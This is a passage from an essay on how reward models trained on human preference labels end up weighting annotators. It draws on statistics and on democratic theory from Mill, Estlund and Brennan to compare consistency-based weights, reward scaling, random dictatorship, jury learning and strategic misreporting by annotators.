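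*Rationalising the 'irrational'*, an interview study by Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, gives some support to this concern. Respondents thought aloud as they chose, and some whom the statistical tests labelled irrational gave reasons that made sense. When people seemed to prefer less of a good thing, they had often inferred information the survey hadn't stated. For example, a person might reject the cheaper of two otherwise identical clinics because they suspect a low price means poor care.

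Excluding people who always choose by one attribute can remove a large part of a sample. In *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, a study of out-of-hours care by family doctors, 45% of respondents showed this pattern. The complexity of the choices contributed to it, so some respondents may have been simplifying a hard task. Others may care about one attribute far more than the rest. An annotator who always picks the more accurate answer is very consistent and would have a high β in a model that includes accuracy, but a test that requires people to trade accuracy against length would exclude them.

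Removing a share s of a sample moves the plain average by s times the difference between the average of the people who stay and the average of those removed. A rule that removes 45% of people therefore has a large effect unless the two groups want nearly the same things, while a rule that removes very few people has little effect.

In *An exploration of the non-iterative time trade-off method to value health states*, respondents chose between lives of different length and quality. Very few failed a test of logical consistency, and removing them had a negligible effect. More respondents chose the same option throughout. Removing them raised the estimated values of selected health states by 0.14 on average in several versions of the survey, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is dead. The choices alone don't show whether someone who always picks the same option isn't reading the questions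 or refuses on principle to give up any years of life.

Other exclusion rules are based on how people answered. Nguyen and colleagues excluded anyone who spent less than 4.5 minutes on the 32 choices, because their trials showed that reading and completing the tasks took at least that long. This rule is close to Bernheim and Rangel's idea of a suspect choice, since it doesn't depend on which options the person picked. *Developing an Australian utility value set for the Early Childhood Oral Health Impact Scale-4D* kept all its respondents in the main analysis. It repeated the analysis without people who had failed a question with an obvious answer, and again without those who had answered a repeated question differently, which lets readers see what each exclusion changes. The repeated question is the more doubtful test, because it is also likely to exclude people who were nearly indifferent.

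Annotation projects sometimes exclude people after seeing that they disagree with other annotators. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected judgments of sexism in 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. In their first pilot, they required annotators to live in the relevant country. After some of the labels "diverged markedly" from the rest, they also required annotators to have been born there and to hold its nationality.

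This is reasonable for a project that aims to record how each dialect community judges sexism. But the stricter rule excludes immigrants, who may have stable views. The final pool had nine people aged 20 to 31, three per dialect, with one woman in each group. The dataset preserves their disagreements but has no judgments from anyone over 31.

### What annotation studies haven't measured

There is much clearer evidence that annotators' judgments differ than that some groups judge less consistently than others. According to Xu and Jurgens, moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does, and personality is related to how lenient people are. For less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether words are similar, demographic characteristics don't consistently explain the differences. These findings concern what people choose, not how consistently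 they choose it. The finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time is an overall rate, so it doesn't show whether some groups are less consistent than others.

None of these studies measures whether consistency and values covary in AI preference data. In the Dutch experiment, measured consistency varied with age and education, and other work shows that annotators' values vary with their background. But these findings together don't establish that less consistent annotators want different answers from more consistent ones, since most of the variation in both consistency and values could lie within groups.

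Developers can at least check the part of an annotator's influence that comes from label counts. When label counts (n) differ, n × β replaces β in the covariance formula. The counts can vary widely. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe a hate speech dataset in which 18 annotators gave an average of 4,807 labels each, with a standard deviation of 3,185. Developers know these counts exactly, so they can compare the choices of the annotators who gave the most labels with everyone else's.

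Repeated comparisons would provide evidence of how consistent annotators are. Suppose annotators who usually pick long answers contradict themselves on 20% of repeated pairs, and those who usually pick short answers do so on 30%. If all pairs are equally hard, the two groups pick their usual answer 89% and 82% of the time. With a shared b, labels from the short-answer group then pull a fitted gap near zero about 18% less, on average, than labels from the long-answer group. If the developer instead set each group's b in proportion to the log odds of its usual answer, the short-answer group's labels would pull 41% less.

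Such a result could still be explained in two ways, since repeated questions can't separate noise from strength of preference. If people who like short answers make more mistakes, the pooled model understates what they want. If they care less about length, they should have less influence on a plain average of values. The study would therefore also need evidence about the cause, such as comprehension questions or a second round with a clearer interface.

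## Should consistent people have more say?

Suppose a developer ran such a study and found that annotators who like short answers really do make more mistakes than those who like long ones. Whether their labels should then count for less is partly a moral question. The argument for giving consistent people more weight needs three premises:

1. People's choices report on something they can get right or wrong.
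2. Someone who chooses consistently is more likely to get it right.
3. Someone who is more likely to get it right should have more weight.

The argument resembles an old case for rule by the wise. In *Making truth safe for democracy*, the philosopher David Estlund breaks that case into three claims: political judgments can be true or false, a few people know the truth much better than others, and their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power. A developer who weights people by β must also assume that consistency is a sign of knowledge.

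### Facts, morals and tastes

If two answers give different maximum doses of a painkiller, at most one is correct, and an annotator who prefers the wrong one is mistaken, whatever their values. Nitzan and Paroush derived their log-odds weights for questions like this.

Moral questions that concern everyone are less clear. Suppose a landlord wants help wording an advertisement so that families with children won't apply, and one answer complies while the other refuses. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) opposes rule by the wise, but he thinks that denying moral truth is a poor way to resist it. He asks readers to accept only that if gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust. Few people believe that nothing is unjust, so few can deny that some moral answers are better than others. If he is right, an annotator can be wrong about the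 advertisement. But the developer can't measure who is right without first taking a side.

People can even be wrong about their own interests. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what a very powerful AI system should aim at, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. An annotator makes the same kind of mistake if they pick the long answer about necklaces because they expect more information, when it only repeats itself.

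This is a good reason to correct Fred's choice by Fred's own standard, but it doesn't give anyone else's choice more weight. Someone who never mixes up boxes knows no better than Fred whether Fred wants a diamond. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes, but he made an exception for private matters. He thought that if something concerns only one of two people, that person may follow their own opinion "however much wiser the other may be than himself".

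Training one assistant for everybody can turn matters of private taste into joint decisions. If A likes long answers and B likes short ones, two personal assistants could satisfy both, but a single reward model has to favour one length. Mill thought that wiser people should have more say in joint decisions, but a measure of wisdom can't settle this one because neither A nor B is wiser about length.

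A better defence of the first premise starts from the annotator's job. A developer may ask annotators which answer a typical user would find more helpful, regardless of which one they prefer themselves. An annotator can get that wrong, even on a question of taste. The standard is then what users want, so the developer should compare the labels with users' own reports, because an annotator could give the same label every time and still be mistaken about users.

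### What consistency shows

Consistency is related to accuracy. If a person is asked the same question twice and chooses a different option each time, and only one of the two options is right, then one of their answers is wrong. Someone who contradicts themselves on 30% of such repeated questions is therefore wrong in at least 15% of their answers.

Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, built a measure on this connection for judgments that have no answer key. They reason that experts must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones, and they combine the two requirements in a ratio:

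index = variation between ratings of different cases / variation between repeated ratings of the same case

The index distinguished experts from non-experts in two studies, but not in another. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the scores were unrelated to flight experience. This doesn't refute the index, because hours in the air are an imperfect measure of skill at judging weather. But it suggests that developers should test the connection between consistency and knowledge for each task before relying on it.

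Weiss and Shanteau regard a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. For example, suppose Nora scores answers only by word count. She gives the same answer the same score every time, so the denominator of the ratio is zero and her index is infinite.

Tom reads carefully and cares about both honesty and kindness. In 70% of pairs, one answer is both more honest and kinder, and he always picks it. In the other 30%, one answer is more honest and the other is kinder, and he is equally likely to pick either. Suppose every pair has a right answer, Tom is right whenever one answer is both more honest and kinder, and the longer answer is right in 60% of pairs. For each person, the table compares the weight a developer would infer from repeated questions, assuming all pairs are equally hard, with the log-odds weight based on how often that person is right.

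| | Contradictions on repeated pairs | Right answers | Weight inferred from repeats | Weight based on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0% | 60% | Unlimited | 0.4 |
| Tom | 15% | 85% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Weighting by consistency lets Nora overrule any number of people like Tom. A developer could catch her by adding questions with known answers, but her weight would then depend on her accuracy on those questions, and her consistency would add little. Following one rule is also not always a fault. An annotator who always rejects the answer containing a false statement may be the best in the project, but is exactly as consistent as Nora on repeated pairs.

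Tom's divided choices may also be more accurate than a steady person's. If honesty and kindness are evenly balanced in a pair of answers, the true gap in value between the answers is zero, and the Boltzmann model predicts an even split. If a colleague always picks the blunt answer, those choices would imply a large gap that doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky defends giving less weight to some kinds of inconsistency. He proposes that an AI system act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. He calls self-contradiction in those wishes "muddle". A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might then lose to a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%, in which case each person in the smaller group would count at least six times as much as each person in the larger one.

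His proposal is more careful than weighting raw choices by β. It applies the discount only after imagining that people have learned and thought more, which would remove many ordinary mistakes. It also discounts a muddled wish more when the wish favours an action than when it opposes one. If Tom were still torn, his mixed feelings would count for little in favour of a blunter assistant but for more against it. In the 60-to-10 example, though, the smaller group's preference is stronger as well as clearer. Strength is a reason to give a preference more weight when averaging people's interests, but it is much less obvious that clarity is one when the people with less clear preferences are torn between things that both matter.

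### Mill's extra votes

Even if consistency did indicate better judgment, the developer would need a reason to give people with better judgment more weight. Mill argues that when two people disagree about something that concerns them both, one has to give way, and it is more unjust if the person with better judgment does. He thought everyone should have a vote, but foremen, merchants, members of the professions and university graduates might have two or more. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that Mill wanted this arrangement to last indefinitely, contrary to the common reading of it as a temporary measure.

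Mill attached conditions that weighting by β would have trouble meeting. He thought we can judge with some accuracy which large groups are wiser, but that such judgments are "impossible as between individuals". A method that estimates β for each annotator tries to make them between individuals. He also required that people with fewer votes be able to understand the reason, and that even the poorest person be able to earn extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. An annotator can prepare for an examination, and can understand it much more easily than a parameter from a likelihood fit.

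Mill's firmest condition was that the people with extra votes, or the class to which most of them belong, must never be able to outweigh everyone else. Log-odds weights have no such limit. In the earlier example, A at β = 3 outweighs B and C together whenever each votes once. Mill's argument therefore gives some support to unequal weights but counts against letting a statistical formula set them without a cap.

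### Brennan's case for excluding the incompetent

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, one relies on conspiracy theories, and one convicts a defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. From this he derives the competence principle, which says it is unjust to use force to take away people's life, liberty or property, or to significantly change their prospects, because of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Elections also impose serious decisions on people who can't refuse them, so he would limit the vote to citizens who can show they are competent, perhaps through an examination.

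Brennan argues only that restricting the vote would be less unjust than letting everyone vote, not that it would be fully just. Reasonable people could dispute any examination. A woman who knows nothing about the candidates may still vote sensibly because she follows her well-informed sister, and no written test would detect that.

The jury argument fits some annotation work better than other work. An assistant's answers about emergency medicine can change a patient's life, and the patient may have no say in whether a hospital uses the assistant. It would be wrong to train that assistant on labels from people who hadn't read the answers. The argument is weaker for the length of a reply about necklaces, because little is at stake and a user who dislikes it can usually go elsewhere.

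The principle also gives reasons to withhold power from the incompetent, but it doesn't imply that the most competent deserve extra power. Brennan relies on this difference to defend his view, because he thinks it is easier to show that some people should not rule than that others should. A developer could use the principle to justify removing a label that someone chose at random, but not to justify giving a person at β = 3 six times the weight of an attentive person at β = 0.5.

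### Why knowing best may not be enough

Estlund's best-known objection is that expertise doesn't by itself confer authority. Someone can be correct about what the law should be without having any right to impose it. Similarly, a doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound, Estlund argues that if knowing best were enough, we would have to decide whether Catholics had a right to rule by deciding whether Catholicism was true. He thinks the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

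Estlund allows some claims to authority, but he requires that their justification be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, which excludes crazy and vicious views but includes many mistaken ones. Experts might exist, but he asks, "Who will know the knowers?" Their claim to authority could still fail this test because reasonable people can't agree on who the experts are.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund applies the test to Mill. He grants that a better-educated population would tend to rule more wisely, but denies that giving the educated part of a population more votes must help. If the people who sought education were more racist than others, their racism might cancel the benefit of their education. The educated could also share some bias that nobody has yet thought to measure. Estlund doesn't claim that they do, but he thinks it is enough that a reasonable person could worry about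 it.

The same worry applies to consistent annotators. In the Dutch experiment, younger, better-educated and higher-income people tended to choose more consistently. They might also share a view about how an assistant should speak to someone who can't pay the rent. Adjusting for income and education would account for known differences, but a user could still reasonably doubt that the developer had found all the relevant ones.

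Caplan answers in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities give orders too. He argues that a panel of economists that blocks a tariff stops the majority from bossing consumers around, and that if giving orders because you know better is arrogant, giving them without knowing better is more so. In another Cato Unbound contribution (2006), he adds that "because I know best" seems a better reason than "because there are more of us". Estlund, in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), accepts that a majority gives orders as much as a panel would, but still thinks superior knowledge is the wrong kind of reason for having that power.

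The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues more broadly that if reasonable disagreement is enough to reject rule by the knowledgeable, it is also enough to reject democracy and every other plausible arrangement. This is a serious problem for deriving equal weights from Estlund's test alone. An annotator who spends ten minutes on each pair could reasonably object to a rule that lets two people who barely read the answers outvote her. Estlund would reply that equal votes at least avoid ranking people by wisdom, a comparison he expects reasonable people to reject. That makes equal weights a sensible starting point, but it doesn't show that nobody could reasonably object to them.

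Two other arguments against the third premise don't rely on general acceptability. Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that citizens in a diverse society may have reason to follow different experts, and then no expert has authority over all of them. Similarly, an annotator who wants brief answers but often misreads them might sensibly defer to a careful annotator who also wants brevity, but has no such reason to defer to a careful one who wants detail. A single set of weights can't reflect that difference.

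In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's reasoning doesn't rule out every form of rule by the knowledgeable, but he offers a more modest objection to such rule. The options available may depend on who decides, so a less skilled group choosing its second-best option might do better than experts choosing the best option from a poorer set. A value-learning project could face this problem if annotators stopped trying once they learned that their labels counted for little. The careful annotators' judgments would then have more weight, but the developer would have less information about what everyone else wanted.

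### Equal standing

Some philosophers defend democracy as part of a society in which people relate to each other as equals. On this view, giving A six votes and B one wrongs B, even if A has better judgment and the outcome improves. A defender of weighting can reply that equal rights don't imply equal judgment, and that we can fully respect someone while trusting their opinion less.

Estlund doubts that fairness alone can justify democracy. Tossing a coin between two proposals would treat everyone equally, because nobody could affect the outcome, and it would be much cheaper than an election. He concludes that people also want the decision to reflect intelligent views. But a coin toss ignores people's views, and someone who cares about equal standing can demand that a decision respond to each person's view as well as treat everyone alike. Counting each view equally meets both demands, while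 Mill's scheme responds to each view but doesn't treat everyone alike.

How far this applies to annotators depends on why the developer asked for their judgments. A contractor who checks arithmetic has no claim to equal influence over whether a sum is correct. The people who will use the assistant, or live with its effects, have a much better claim to influence its manners and moral advice, but most of them will never label anything. If annotators differ from these people in relevant ways, giving every annotator equal weight is a poor substitute for giving equal weight to everyone affected.

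### What it costs to ignore reliability

The statistical case for weighting is strong when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose A, B and C all prefer x by one unit and vote once each, still with β = 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. Under simple majority, x wins 84% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, A decides alone and x wins 95% of the time. Equal votes, though meant to protect B and C, would therefore harm them, because they get what they want more often when they have no influence.

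Equal weights also waste labels. For small gaps, a label's average support for the better option is proportional to β, while its random variation is about the same whoever gives it. The precision of an equally weighted total therefore depends on the square of the mean β. The best weights are proportional to β, and their precision depends on the mean of β². To reach the same precision,

labels needed with equal weights / labels needed with the best weights ≈ 1 + (standard deviation of β / mean β)²

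If the standard deviation is half the mean, the project needs 25% more labels. That could be expensive when each label takes an hour of a doctor's time.

When a group shares values, independent random error mostly reduces precision, and the developer can make up for that by collecting more labels. When values differ, weighting can change which answer wins, and more labels don't correct that. Suppose four people have β = 1 and ten have β = 0.5. If all fourteen want x, equal weights require about 12% more labels than weighting by β to reach the same precision. If instead the four prefer x by one unit, the ten prefer y by one unit, and each person gives the same number of labels, y gets 52% of the labels and wins when the learner uses the same b for everyone. Setting b to each person's true β makes x win, although ten of the fourteen want y just as strongly as the others want x. Additional labels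 would only make the learner more confident in x.

Random error also reduces the ten people's influence under a shared b, because their mistakes partly cancel their votes, as B's and C's did earlier. Inferring each person's reward separately and then averaging would mostly avoid this, but the rewards would need a common unit, which the choices alone don't provide.

Weighting people by reliability is much easier to justify when they label whether a program runs than when they label whether a joke is in poor taste. When a developer can't tell whether people disagree through error or through values, unequal weights may result in an assistant built for the wrong people. Equal weights may waste part of the labelling budget and, if errors are large or labels scarce, produce worse answers for everyone. More labels can reduce the problems with equal weights, which is a reason to start with them where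 values could plausibly differ.

### Children and people with cognitive disabilities

Brennan observes that all modern democracies are slightly selective about competence, since they exclude children from voting because they consider them incompetent. Mill likewise excludes people "under positive tutelage" from his claim that everyone should have a voice. These exclusions concern who makes decisions and don't imply that a child's pain or happiness matters less than an adult's.

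A parent who makes a six-year-old take medicine gives little weight to the child's judgment but a great deal to the child's welfare. A reward model learned only from choices can't weigh the two separately, because each label is both evidence about what is good for someone and that person's only influence on the result.

Suppose a child and an adult prefer different reading voices, each by one unit. The child picks the preferred voice 55% of the time, and the adult 95%. If the learner uses the same b for both, the adult's labels pull the fitted gap about nine times as hard as the child's, on average, when that gap is zero. If b equals each person's true β, they pull about 132 times as hard. The child's answers are much weaker evidence of what the child wants, so the learner should be less certain about it. But that uncertainty is no reason to care less about whether the child can enjoy the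 story.

The same distinction matters for adults with cognitive disabilities. Someone may answer a long written comparison differently each time and still know which voice frightens them. Their low measured β may partly reflect the format, and pictures or a shorter question might produce steadier answers. If their choices remain erratic, a developer can collect more choices, watch how the person reacts, or ask people who know the person well. Each method can go wrong, especially if carers report their own preferences. Setting a low b and doing nothing more is worse, because the assistant then serves other people's preferences while the model's average error still looks small.

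More labels don't always resolve the moral question. A young child may consistently prefer a story that gives them nightmares, but a parent may have good reason to overrule that preference. The parent would have to weigh the harm to the child no matter how consistently the child chose the story.

### Whether to state the weights

A developer who fits a reward model always uses some value of b, even if the formula omits it, so the choice affects people's influence even when nobody discusses it. Halpern and colleagues argue that describing reward learning as statistical estimation makes reconciling conflicting labels look like a technical detail. They recommend the language of voting theory partly because it makes such assumptions easier to see and compare.

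People can contest a rule only if they know what it is. Suppose a project halves the weight of annotators who contradict themselves on repeated pairs. An annotator who knows this can object that the repeated pairs differed only in length, which she doesn't care about, or that the translation was poor. If the rule appears only in the training code, she can't object, and the developer may never learn that the test measured the wrong thing. Secrecy also makes it hard to meet Mill's demand for reasons people can understand and Estlund's demand for reasons they could reasonably accept.

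The most practical argument against announcing the rule is that annotators will game it. If they know that contradictions lower their weight, the easiest way to gain influence is to always pick the longer answer, as Nora does. If Tom did this, the developer would see his contradictions fall from 15% to zero, but his share of right answers would drop from 85% to 60%. Keeping the rule secret helps only until annotators notice the repeated questions and tell each other. It would be safer to announce a test that people can pass only by doing the work well.

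Explicit weights can also create conflict. Estlund describes John Rawls's idea that people with very different outlooks can support the same political principles for different reasons. In an annotation project, one person might accept equal weights because they seem fair, and another because they are simple. Once the developer announces that one group's labels count for half, that group has a specific reason to object, and everyone else has an advantage to defend. Some of this conflict would be useful, because the difference in influence existed before the announcement, when the people with less influence had no chance to object.

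Publishing individual weights would also rank annotators publicly. Mill thought only a fool would take offence at others having more votes, provided he still had one himself. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that excluding people from the vote as incompetent would damage public discussion by devaluing the people excluded. This argument applies most directly to annotators whose weight is zero. But a published weight of 0.1 might lead colleagues to treat someone's opinion in much the same way, especially if low weights were common among older people or those working in a second language.

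A published number may also look more exact than the evidence allows. Suppose an annotator contradicts themselves on 4 of 20 repeated pairs. If all the pairs are equally hard and each answer is an independent attempt, the best estimate of their log-odds weight is 2.1. A 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.1, so one more or one fewer lapse in attention could noticeably change their place in a ranking. The interval accounts only for chance in those 20 pairs, not for the possibility that the annotator was nearly indifferent, or torn like Tom.

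The uncertainty in the estimate for each annotator is a reason to use cruder weights, or equal ones, whether or not the developer publishes anything, because keeping the estimate secret doesn't make it more accurate. The concern about humiliation applies to naming individuals and is only a weak objection to publishing the rule itself. A developer can tell everyone how the project decides each annotator's influence and why, privately show each annotator their own estimate and its margin of error, and give them a way to challenge it.

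## Ways to set influence openly

A developer can explain how a project sets each annotator's influence only if somebody chose it. In a pooled fit, a person's influence depends on how many labels they give, how consistently they choose, and what value of the rationality parameter b the modeller assumes. Nobody chooses the combined result. A more open design separates how sure the developer is about what a person values from how much that person's values should count.

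### Separate rewards with stated weights

In the most direct design, the developer fits a reward function to each person's choices, puts the functions on a common scale, and adds them up with published weights. If A, B and C each have a weight of one third, their stated influence doesn't depend on how erratic their choices are.

This requires a record of who gave each label, since win shares alone can't identify a group's average reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the error in estimating that average can be arbitrarily large, even with two people and two answers. Suppose 75% of the labels favour x. Both people may prefer x by 1.1 units, or one may be indifferent while the other prefers x by 20 units, or by 200. The win shares look the same in each case, but the average reward gap is 1.1, 10 or 100.

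Separate fits also take more computing resources. Shirali and colleagues looked for a less demanding approach using methods such as DPO, which train the assistant directly on comparisons. They found that even if every type of user labels every pair, a training objective that reliably leads to the best average reward can use only the pairs on which all types agree. The disputed pairs, which show where values differ, go unused. They conclude that a developer who wants to use all the data has to train individual reward models, which requires extra training and storage.

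### Putting rewards on a common scale

Choices reveal only β × reward, so the fitted rewards of a consistent person look larger than those of an erratic person with the same values. Dividing each person's rewards by a measure of their own size removes β. There are several ways to do this, and each makes a different interpersonal comparison:

- **Equal range** gives everyone's favourite answer 1 and their least favourite 0. Economists call the sum of rewards scaled this way relative utilitarianism. It assumes that going from the worst answer to the best matters equally to everyone.
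- **Equal variance** divides each person's rewards by their standard deviation across the answers. It assumes that a typical difference between answers matters equally to everyone.
- **Equal sum** measures each person's rewards from their least favourite answer and scales them to add up to 1. It assumes that everyone has the same total amount of liking to divide among the answers.

These rules can produce different winners. In the earlier example, type P values x, y and z at 6, 1 and 4, and type Q values them at 3, 9 and 4. The table shows each option's average value across the two types after each kind of scaling.

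| Scaling | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (true rewards) | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 | y |
| Equal range | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | x and y tie |
| Equal variance | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.17 | x |
| Equal sum | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | y |

With enough data, none of the three scaled results changes if Q becomes more erratic, whereas in the pooled fit this moved y to last place. But the scaling removes strength of preference along with β, so someone who would be happy with any of the answers has as much influence as someone who finds one of them insulting.

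The scaling also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose the developer adds a fourth answer, which P values at −9 and Q at 3. P's range grows from 5 to 15, so P's gap between x and y becomes a much smaller share of that range. Under equal range, y's average rises to 0.83 while x's stays at 0.50. A developer who wanted y to win could add an answer that only P hates.

Annotators can exploit the scaling too. If someone's true scaled rewards are 1 for x, 0.6 for y and 0 for z, they can help x by claiming to like y no better than z. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) presents Mehestan, a method that puts voters' scores on a common scale, even when each voter scores only some of the options, and limits how far any one voter can move the result. The tighter this limit, the more participants the method needs to recover even a preference that everyone shares.

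In real data, much of the difference between people can be a difference in scale. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices in four domains. In decisions about who should receive a kidney or donated food, participants differed mostly in the size of their fitted preferences. In trolley problems and judgments of AI answers, they also disagreed about direction. Since size is β × strength, the kidney and food participants may differ in how much they care or only in how steadily they choose. Either way, simply adding up the fitted rewards gives more weight to people whose rewards are larger.

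### The weight hidden in a cautious estimate

When each person provides only a few labels, fitting each person's values separately is unreliable. Statisticians usually use a hierarchical model instead, which treats each person's values as a draw from a group distribution. The estimate for each person then combines their own labels with the group average.

For a small gap, a label carries information b²/4. If people's gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the group distribution adds information of 1. After n labels, the part of the estimate that comes from the person's own labels is therefore

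own share = (n × b²/4) / (n × b²/4 + 1)

After 20 labels, 98% of the estimate for someone with a rationality parameter of b = 3 comes from their own labels, compared with 56% for someone with b = 0.5. The rest comes from the group average. The second person would need 36 times as many labels to match the first person's precision, because precision is proportional to the square of b.

Relying on the group average is sensible when the aim is to serve one person whose labels are few or noisy, but it causes a problem when the developer then combines people's estimates. The group average comes from the same labels, and in the standard model each person's data count towards it in proportion to their own share. Averaging the adjusted estimates with equal weights therefore gives exactly the same result as averaging the unadjusted estimates with people's own shares as weights. The published weights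 are equal, but the person at b = 3 has about 1.8 times the influence of the person at b = 0.5. The ratio is 12 to 1 with one label each and 1.08 to 1 with 200.

For A, B and C, this is enough to change the winner. The hierarchical average favours x, which only A prefers, until each person has given about 15 labels, after which it favours y.

A developer can avoid this by using the adjusted estimates for personal assistants and the unadjusted ones for the group total. After 20 labels, the unadjusted estimate for someone like B has a typical error of 0.9 units, but the average across 1,000 such people has a typical error of about 0.03. If a person's labels all agree, the best-fitting gap is infinite, which happens more than a third of the time with 20 labels from A. A published cap on the size of any gap solves this problem but understates some strong preferences.

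Methods that learn each user's reward from a handful of choices may also weight users in a hidden way. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that place every user in a shared low-dimensional space, for example as a mixture of a few common reward functions. These systems will probably place a user with few or erratic labels close to a common pattern. Developers can test for this with simulated users whose values they know. They change only the erratic users' values, refit the model, and check whether the combined reward moves as far as the stated weights imply.

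### More and easier data for erratic people

Another approach is to learn everyone's values equally well. Doing this person by person takes a lot of labeling. If A gives 20 labels, B has to give 720 for the same precision, which takes 24 hours at two minutes per label.

Making the task easier often takes less effort than collecting more labels. If a translation or a clearer screen raised B's β from 0.5 to 1.5, B would need 80 labels instead of 720. Recruiting more people takes even less effort when the developer only wants a group's average. Members of a group differ from each other, so much of the uncertainty comes from who took part. If gaps within each group have a standard deviation of 1 and everyone gives 20 labels, a group of people like B needs only about 1.8 times as many members as a group of people like A.

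Extra labels from one person improve the estimate of that person's reward, but in a pooled fit they also give that person more influence. A developer who collects 720 labels from B should therefore fit B's reward separately, or scale down each of B's labels so that B doesn't gain influence by answering more questions.

This assumes that the person looks erratic because of noise. If B barely cares which answer wins, the extra labels will mostly confirm that. Paying per label can also distort the design, because if people who contradict themselves get more work, annotators have a reason to do so. A flat fee for taking part removes that incentive.

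### Rankings, random draws and juries

A ranking doesn't include β, so once the developer knows that B prefers y to x, it doesn't matter whether B picks y 62% or 99% of the time. If each of the three people has one vote, y beats x by two to one.

The developer still has to infer the rankings from noisy labels. After B has labelled the pair 20 times, the majority of B's labels favours y about 86% of the time (counting half of the ties) and x the other 14%. On average, B therefore casts a net 0.73 of a vote for y, while A casts almost a full vote for x. After five labels each, B's average vote is only 0.44. Rankings reduce the influence of consistency but don't remove it until people have given enough labels.

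When several people rank answers, the majority preferences can also form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. For such cases, Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, which spreads probability over the answers in the cycle. It applies the idea behind Nash learning to a fixed set of answers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler use of chance, called a random dictatorship. For each request, the system draws one person, with probabilities the designer fixed in advance, and answers as that person would want. The developer doesn't have to store a model of each person. They prove that if people's rewards are weighted sums of a fixed set of features, one trained model can match the draw's average effect on everybody, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

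Pooled RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. If the assistant chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, it in effect draws a labeller at random and copies one of their noisy labels. For A, B and C, the pooled system gives x 57% of the time, while a random dictatorship with equal probabilities gives x 33% of the time, the share of people who prefer it. In pooled RLHF, the composition of the labelling pool determines how likely each person is to be drawn, so a developer who publishes these probabilities is disclosing a choice that every project makes.

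Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. If a few people care a great deal and everyone else leans slightly the other way, the system mostly does what everyone else wants, which can lower average reward by any amount. This pattern didn't arise in the researchers' four datasets, so the loss there was limited. But they calculated the loss from the fitted rewards, so the result depends on treating the size of each person's fitted preference as a measure of how strongly that person feels.

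The designer can protect such minorities with floors, which require that nobody's welfare falls below a stated level. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that imposing floors is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below their floor. They tested floors on 2,387 annotators' judgments of AI answers. Pooled RLHF, random dictatorship and the plain utilitarian sum all left some annotators worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Floors prevented that but lowered average welfare, and the loss came from a small number of people. A floor set at the random level doesn't depend on anyone's β, because doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change whether they are better or worse off than under random choice.

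Developers can use quotas to set how much influence each group has. Belay and colleagues describe jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues. The system models every annotator, selects jurors from representative groups and predicts the jury's joint verdict on a new text. Each group's share of the seats is its stated weight, so a developer can give 4 of 12 seats to a group that makes up a third of users but 5% of annotators.

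The method depends on people being willing to share information such as their gender, race, education, politics and religion, which they could misreport to win a seat in a small group. It also fills the seats with predictions, which may be poor for annotators with few labels. Belay and colleagues note that annotators in one well-known emotion dataset labelled between 3 and 4,800 examples each. A model that has seen only three of a juror's labels must rely mostly on what similar people said, so its predictions may in effect reflect the average member of the juror's group.

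### When people misreport on purpose

Once annotators know the rule, they may answer strategically. A pooled fit applies the Borda rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review, notes that annotators can gain by answering strategically under that rule. Suppose three annotators rank y first, x second and z last, and two rank x first, y second and z last. If all five answer honestly and without error, y wins 80% of its comparisons and x wins 70%, so y ranks first. If the two who favor x claim to prefer z to y, y's share falls to 60% and x ranks first.

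Fitting each person's reward separately doesn't prevent this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two labellers and two features, which could be detail and warmth. One labeller cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Honest reports give a total reward of 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so A wins. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeller's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the true total falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, one person who misreports can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

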